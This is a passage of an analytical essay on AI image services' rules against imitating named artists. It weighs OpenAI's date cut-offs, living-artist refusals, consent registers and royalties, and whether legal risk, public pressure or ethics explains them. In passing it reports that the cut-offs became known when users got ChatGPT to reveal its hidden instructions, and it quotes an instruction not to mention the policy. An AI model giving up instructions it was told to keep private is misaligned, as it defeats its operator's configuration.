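Many requests concern artists whose estates still hold copyright. In McCormack's sample of Midjourney prompts from October and November 2023, five of the ten most-named artists were dead. The work of four of them (Frank Frazetta, Gertrude Abercrombie, William Baziotes and David Smith) was still in copyright in life-plus-70 countries, while Mucha's was not. The 1912 rule would have blocked all ten names, and the living-artist rule only five. In the same team's sample of Stable Diffusion prompts from 2022, nine of the top ten artists were living, so the two rules would have differed on only one name.

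The main objection to the date rules is that they block requests that don't reduce any living person's income from their own work. Mucha alone accounts for many of these requests, since Kapwing found his name in more Midjourney prompts than any other artist's. Most of these requests are probably harmless. McCormack and colleagues found that people used these systems largely for recreation, with colouring books and Christmas among the common topics.

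The date rules also fail to protect living artists from other kinds of request. In *Art, A.I. and Ownership*, O'Rourke (2023) asked DALL·E 3 for a picture like those of the British street artist Banksy. The model declined to use his style directly and offered stencil-like street art instead, but O'Rourke considered the result a replica of Banksy's mural *Balloon Girl*. This was one person's test, but it shows that removing an artist's name can fail to prevent even a close copy of a single work. OpenAI's 2025 exception for studio styles left another gap, and Pixar was among the most popular style terms in all three of McCormack's samples.

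The 1912 cut-off is also much earlier than either of the rule's plausible purposes requires. If the aim is to protect living artists without checking who is alive, a 1940 cut-off would have covered practically all of them, because anyone who had finished an artistic career before then would have been over 100 in 2024. It would also have let users name Klimt, Monet and Mucha. If the aim is to protect estates, the natural limit is the end of copyright, with a small margin for artists who retired long before they died.

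The date rules don't closely track any of the five harms. They come closest with estates' loss of licensing income, the harm with the least evidence, but they also block imitation of decades of artists whose estates no longer have a copyright to license. Their best feature is that they are unlikely to allow imitation of a living artist by mistake, and the same would be true of a later cut-off.

### Other ways to draw the line

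The living-artist rule fits the evidence better, because only living artists can lose commissions or say what they want. A service could reduce the rule's two weaknesses fairly easily by treating an artist as living unless it has good evidence of a death, and by continuing to refuse the name for a fixed period afterwards, say ten years. That period would protect a grieving family while still allowing requests that name Monet. Users could still get around the rule by describing the style instead.

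A single rule for all living artists can't satisfy all of them, because they want different things. A consent register would let each artist decide. Some would agree to imitation. McCormack and colleagues mention that Peter Mohrbacher, one of the most-named artists in 2022, talked of using Midjourney as a kind of personalised image model, and that Ruan Jia suggested AI for brainstorming within artistic teams. Others want payment or a change in the law. One artist quoted in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) proposed a tax on using AI art trained on artists' work.

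If a service may imitate any artist who hasn't objected, a register has the same problem as opt-outs from training, because most artists will never hear of it. If the service must instead refuse to imitate anyone who hasn't agreed, the register becomes a living-artist rule with exceptions for those who consent, which is better for artists. Estates could also join for as long as copyright lasts.

A register could also support payments to artists. In Wang's second experiment, buyers valued wall art more when the artist received a royalty on each sale, while a flat fee for training made no clear difference. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* suggests paying artists according to how often users type their names, much as music streaming services pay per play. The sums might be small. At one cent per prompt, the 93,000 prompts that Lexica counted for Rutkowski would have earned him $930, far less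 than most illustrators need to live on for a month. Users could also avoid the charge by describing his style instead of typing his name. Goetze argues that even a working royalty scheme would leave artists with fewer opportunities to earn a living from new work.

Limits on commercial use would separate the birthday card from the 500 book covers. They would match the harm of lost commissions more closely than any date rule, because a publisher is far more likely than a birthday-card maker to have hired an illustrator. But the company running an image service doesn't know where a picture will end up. It can forbid commercial imitation of living artists in its terms, but it depends on marketplaces and publishers to notice violations. Free pictures can also crowd out an artist's real work in search results as easily as paid ones.

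Rules against false attribution would apply to all four groups, since a fake Van Gogh misleads a buyer just as a fake Rutkowski does. They need no cut-off date and leave people free to imitate openly. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* mentions that some art-sharing platforms ban pictures made with an artist's name in the prompt. Such a ban goes further than an attribution rule, but it is as hard to enforce as Adobe Stock's.

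The best policy for a service that keeps its model on its own servers is probably to refuse requests that name living artists unless the artist has agreed, keep refusing for some years after an artist's death, and forbid false credits to artists of any period. An illustrator whose style appears on 500 uncredited covers would still have little protection if the publisher described her style without naming her or fine-tuned its own model on her pictures.

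## Legal risk, public pressure and ethics as explanations of the rules

The wish to prevent harm doesn't fully explain OpenAI's date rules, because OpenAI could have protected living artists without refusing requests that name Monet. Fear of lawsuits is the obvious alternative. O'Reilly's *Beyond Imitation* links the 1912 rule to copyright, on the assumption that work by artists who died more than 100 years ago is in the public domain. But OpenAI may also have been responding to complaints from artists and demands from users, or its staff may have thought it wrong to imitate a working artist by name.

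### What each explanation predicts

Legal risk, public pressure and ethics can each lead a company to the same refusal. But the company's motive should affect whom it protects, what it says and when it changes the rule.

| | Legal risk | Public and commercial pressure | Ethical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Anyone who could win in court, or make the company spend heavily to defend itself | Anyone who can attract attention, or whose cooperation the company wants | Anyone imitation could hurt, however obscure |
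| How the company explains the rule | Briefly, or not at all | As a response to creators and users | By the harm, or the lack of consent |
| When the rule changes | After rulings, new lawsuits or legal threats | After complaints, rivals' launches or business deals | After new evidence about harm or artists' wishes |

The timing of rule changes is probably the best test of which explanation is right, because a company can describe almost any rule as respect for creators. But timing doesn't separate the explanations cleanly, since a lawsuit is bad publicity as well as a legal risk, and artists who complain loudly may also be right.

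Legal caution poorly explains a rule that protects only living artists, because an estate such as Picasso's still has decades of copyright left and can afford lawyers. Public pressure or ethical concern fits the living-artist rule better, since the artists who objected in 2022 were alive. The date rules also covered estates, which is consistent with legal caution.

### "Not legally necessary"

The most direct evidence comes from Che Chang, OpenAI's deputy general counsel in June 2023. At a conference on art and the law in San Francisco, Adam Sterling, an assistant dean at Berkeley's law school, asked him how OpenAI was responding to artists who complained that DALL-E helped people make unlawful versions of their work. Chang said OpenAI would soon stop allowing pictures in the style of living artists, "even though it's not legally necessary" (Eslinger, 2023, *OpenAI To Bar Users From Copying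 Living Artists, Atty Says*).

This is strong evidence against the simplest legal explanation, that OpenAI's lawyers thought the law required the refusal. Chang was one of those lawyers, and he announced the rule about four months before it appeared in the DALL·E 3 system card.

But Chang had good reason to say this whether or not he believed it. Artists were already suing Stability AI and Midjourney, and a lawyer who said publicly that the law required such a rule would have helped anyone who wanted to sue OpenAI next. To reduce its legal risk, a company may also adopt a rule that the law does not require, just as it may settle a case it expects to win. The law was also changing. Another panel at the conference discussed a recent Supreme Court decision that rejected a fair use defence for Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince.

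Some of Chang's other remarks sound ethical. He said that OpenAI did not want to replace artists, and that the public wanted AI "done in a way that's fair", though he found fairness hard to define. But OpenAI still hoped to train on artists' work, which many of them objected to just as much. Someone could sincerely believe that training is fair and that imitating a living artist by name is not. That position is also convenient for OpenAI, which can give up a few names in prompts far more easily than its training data.

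Chang also said that AI "has a pretty bad brand problem", referring to people's fears of widespread, unregulated AI. The remark shows little more than that he was thinking about public opinion, and it is not an admission that the living-artist rule was public relations.

### What OpenAI told the public and the chatbot

In the 2023 system card, OpenAI wrote that the model's ability to imitate artists by name had "raised important questions and concerns within the creative community", and that it had added the refusal in response. It cited a *New York Times* article from that February. A separate section on copyright and trademarks was mostly about characters and designs. There, OpenAI advised commercial users to check their pictures carefully.

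OpenAI's stated reason fits the pressure account best. OpenAI said that artists were concerned, but did not say whether they were right or what harm the refusal would prevent. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* reported that OpenAI gave the same reason in March 2025. The system prompt had changed considerably between the two statements, so the stated reason can't explain those changes.

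Willison (2023) quoted an instruction to ChatGPT not to mention the policy, and a later instruction barred it from discussing copyright policies. Both fit the legal account better, because a chatbot's statements about copyright law could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, so a lawyer would want it to avoid the subject. The instructions also make sense for product reasons, since ChatGPT often explained its refusals badly.

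Publicity is a weak explanation for the date rules. OpenAI announced the living-artist rule, but people learned of the 100-year and 1912 cut-offs only by getting ChatGPT to reveal its instructions. OpenAI could not win much goodwill from Picasso's heirs with a rule it had not made public. Legal caution more easily explains a broad, unannounced restriction.

Conitzer and Leben reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 instructions. They cite the copyright lawyer Rebecca Tushnet, who argues that US law probably allows training on protected work as long as the output doesn't reproduce it. The instructions fit that position because they are meant to keep protected material out of the pictures without changing what the model has learned. In the same prompt, OpenAI restricted copyrighted characters and the likenesses of real people, who might also sue. But Conitzer and Leben were inferring a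 motive from the wording. They also wrote that they could not be sure why OpenAI had removed an unrelated instruction about diversity a few weeks earlier.

Some of OpenAI's general statements go beyond legal compliance. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, lists "Comply with applicable laws" and "Respect creators and their rights" as separate rules. In *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), the company said it considered training to be fair use but also wanted to contribute to a "social contract" with creators.

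The main promise in that second document was Media Manager, an opt-out tool that OpenAI doesn't appear to have released. Wolters Kluwer's *Open AI's vison for a social contract* found few other concrete commitments and suggested that the approach to rights holders could be strategic. The tool would have given OpenAI a large collection of material and information that creators had provided willingly. A company that cared about artists might also have promised such a tool, but it would have had more reason to release it.

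### Why a company might refuse more than the law requires

A company that expects to win a lawsuit over style still has reasons to avoid one. Suppose ChatGPT made 50 million pictures a year from prompts naming living artists, one in five million led to a claim, and each claim cost $300,000 to defend. OpenAI would spend $3 million a year even if it won all ten cases. Refusing those prompts would avoid most of that cost and would only disappoint some users.

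Refusing prompts that name a living artist removes a basis for false endorsement claims and a piece of evidence of copying. The company can point to the refusal to show that it didn't induce users to infringe. But a working refusal shows that the company has some control over what users make, which could count against it in a vicarious liability claim.

OpenAI's lawyers saw a legal benefit in voluntary safeguards in at least one related area. According to its *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024), the company asked the U.S. Copyright Office to consider a safe harbour from liability for providers of tools that can imitate real people. Providers would qualify if they did not induce users to make replicas without consent and took steps to monitor and reduce misuse. The request concerned voices and likenesses, but similar reasoning could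 apply to artists' names.

OpenAI promises to cover business customers against some intellectual property claims, which moves some of their risk to OpenAI. If an illustrator sues a publisher over a generated book cover, OpenAI may have to pay, so it has a reason to prevent images likely to cause disputes. This indemnity excludes customers who ignored the service's restrictions, so each refusal may also reduce what OpenAI owes. Terms from 2026 can't show why OpenAI adopted the living-artist rule in 2023, but they give it a reason to keep such a rule.

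Legal safety is also a selling point. Adobe trains Firefly on licensed pictures in an effort to make it "commercially safe" for businesses, as Axios put it. Adobe's caution about copyright therefore partly reflects what customers want, not only fear of lawsuits.

Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, gave developers advice in 2023 that looks much like OpenAI's procedure. He proposed replacing artists' names in training captions with general descriptions. Failing that, a service could refuse prompts that named a single artist, or rewrite them automatically. He suggested replacing Greg Rutkowski's name with a phrase about high-quality fantasy art with romantic influences. He expected users to lose little, because they mostly typed the name as a shortcut to polished fantasy pictures. He also suggested that the Copyright Office keep a register of artists who did not want their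 names used as prompts.

Sag did not think Rutkowski owned his style. He proposed the change partly because generated pictures were crowding out Rutkowski's own work in searches, which Sag considered a real harm. But he also argued that judges might one day count such precautions in a developer's favour when deciding whether its training was fair use. That gives a company a strong legal motive to refuse an artist's name, even though copyright doesn't require it, because refusing could help the company defend the far more valuable right to train on the artist's pictures.

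No public evidence indicates that OpenAI followed Sag's advice. Still, the advice shows that one rule can serve legal caution and concern for artists equally well, so readers can't tell from its wording alone which mattered more.

### Looser rules in March 2025

The March 2025 image generator is a better test, because OpenAI relaxed many of its rules at once. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the change that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals to preventing specific real-world harm, and that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. She worried that companies overlook the value of jokes and other small pleasures because the worst cases are easier to imagine.

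Jang's post did not mention copyright or artists, so it is only indirect evidence about style. OpenAI gave Axios a similar reason for allowing studio styles, saying that it wanted to offer as much creative freedom as possible and that fans had made "truly delightful" pictures.

The Decoder, in *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, suspected that OpenAI had further reasons for the change. Grok, a rival chatbot, had few limits on pictures, and AI companies faced political pressure in the United States to moderate less. Both would encourage OpenAI to loosen its rules, although The Decoder had no inside account of the decision.

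Legal risk explains this change less well. The previous August, a judge had let the main claims in the artists' case against Stability AI continue, and no later ruling had clearly made it safer to imitate studios. Lawyers may have advised OpenAI that studio styles were free to use, but the same advice would have applied when the 2024 system prompt excluded them. OpenAI seems to have decided that users' enjoyment was worth a risk it had previously avoided.

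Yet OpenAI kept its refusal to imitate living artists' styles, which it could have dropped too if competition with Grok had been its only consideration. It gave living artists stronger protection than politicians and celebrities, who, Jang said, could ask to be put on an opt-out list. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's concern for artists was more than a response to user demand. OpenAI may also have feared a worse reaction from artists, who had already organised against image models.

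### Sora 2 and the move towards permission

In September 2025 OpenAI took a much bigger legal risk with characters. It began telling talent agencies and studios that its new video generator, Sora 2, would use copyrighted material unless the owners opted out, as Babu reported for Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. But Sora 2 would show recognisable public figures only with their permission. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company's approach was to "treat likeness and copyright distinctly", according to Music Business Worldwide.

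OpenAI had refused to imitate living artists' styles even though its own lawyer thought the law didn't require it to refuse, and it was now allowing characters, for which the law probably did require permission. The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app* (2025) quoted the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley saying that OpenAI was "opening themselves up to lawsuits". A company guided mainly by legal caution would have allowed the styles and restricted the characters.

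*OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) reports that copyright owners who wanted to opt out could not ask for blanket protection and had to name specific characters or flag particular videos. Sora 2 came out on 30 September, and users were soon making videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reported that one video showed SpongeBob as a dictator giving a speech.

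Three days after the launch, Sam Altman promised in *Sora update #1* to give owners more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the option to forbid their use altogether. He also planned to share some revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used. He gave commercial reasons, writing that many owners were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to decide how people used their characters.

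No court had ruled against OpenAI in those three days, so pressure explains the timing better than a change in the law. But much of that pressure was legal. Cartoon Brew reported that agencies and studios had warned clients to opt out, and that experts expected lawsuits if the policy stayed. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, insisted even after Altman's post that OpenAI, not copyright owners, was responsible for preventing infringement.

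ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, suspected that OpenAI had planned the controversy for publicity. The launch did benefit from the characters, and Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out* reports that Sora went to the top of the App Store while they were freely available. Futurism also cites a *Hollywood Reporter* account in which agencies accused OpenAI of "purposely misleading" them by telling some owners they would have to opt out and telling others the opposite. The conflicting messages could have been a deliberate tactic or the result of poor coordination before a rushed launch. Altman wrote only that OpenAI had discussed the issue at length beforehand and learned from how people used the product.

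Later that month, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice objected to how users were portraying him. OpenAI and King's estate announced the pause jointly (Gutierrez, 2025). King died in 1968, so a rule limited to living people would not have covered him. OpenAI acted on the family's complaint without waiting for a court to decide whether they had a legal right to the change.

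### The Disney agreement

On 11 December 2025 Disney agreed to let OpenAI use more than 200 of its characters in Sora for three years. OpenAI (2025) said the licence also applied to ChatGPT Images and included costumes, props, vehicles and settings, but not actors' faces or voices. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares. The companies still had to negotiate the final contracts.

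In *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025), Sag said developers could either filter prompts and pictures aggressively to keep Darth Vader out or pay for permission to show him. He thought OpenAI was buying permission for output that would otherwise infringe, not permission to train. OpenAI had drawn much the same distinction in its 2024 letter to the Copyright Office, saying it made deals for uses that "would exceed fair use" but could not license enough data to train advanced models.

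The agreement was a fairly clear case of a business deal changing a content rule. A request for Darth Vader would become acceptable because Disney, which owns the character, had consented, even though the picture would be the same. Legal risk was still part of the reason, since Disney was already suing Midjourney over its characters and had the money to sue OpenAI too.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said that it would discontinue Sora to simplify its products and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal had been entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee. Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026) also reported that the deal was off, three months after the announcement. Permission that depends on a partnership can therefore end because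 one partner closes a product. Neither report suggests that a court ruling or a new view of creators' rights ended this deal.

### Studios and individual artists

Disney and Studio Ghibli have large legal budgets, but for style alone, OpenAI's exception for studios leaves them with less protection on paper than a freelance illustrator gets without having to do anything.

Large owners were better at getting OpenAI to respond. Studios and agencies heard about Sora 2's opt-out before the launch and got a promise of more control within days of the launch. Music Business Worldwide reported that the talent agency WME opted out its entire roster, whereas an illustrator without an agent would have had to learn about the opt-out form and submit requests alone. Visual artists had been waiting for Media Manager since May 2024. Altman's plan to share revenue covered characters, so an illustrator whose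 main asset is a recognisable style would have received nothing from it.

Besides money, copyright law could also explain this difference, because it protects characters better than styles, whoever owns them. Sarah Andersen's striped-shirted cartoon woman may qualify for protection as much as Mickey Mouse does. A fair test would have compared how quickly OpenAI blocked an independent cartoonist's character and a studio's after both owners asked in the same week, but nobody appears to have published one. Without that test, the studios' success could be due to their stronger rights, their lawyers or their value as business partners, and is probably due to all three.

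### What the public record leaves out

OpenAI has not published the discussions in which it chose these rules, so outsiders don't know who proposed the 100-year limit, whether lawyers or product staff moved it to 1912, or whether a particular complaint prompted the change. Different people at the company may have supported the same rule for different reasons.

The available evidence probably understates legal motives. Companies tend to publicise their concern for creators, but they usually keep legal advice confidential, and American courts generally let them withhold it even during a lawsuit. OpenAI did not mention copyright when it explained its living-artist rule, but that is therefore weak evidence that copyright played no part.

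Nearly all of this evidence also concerns OpenAI, so it does not show that Adobe or Microsoft had the same reasons. Even Chang's statement covers only part of OpenAI's policy. He was talking about living artists, months before the first known date rule, and may have had a different view of the legal need to refuse requests for Picasso's style.
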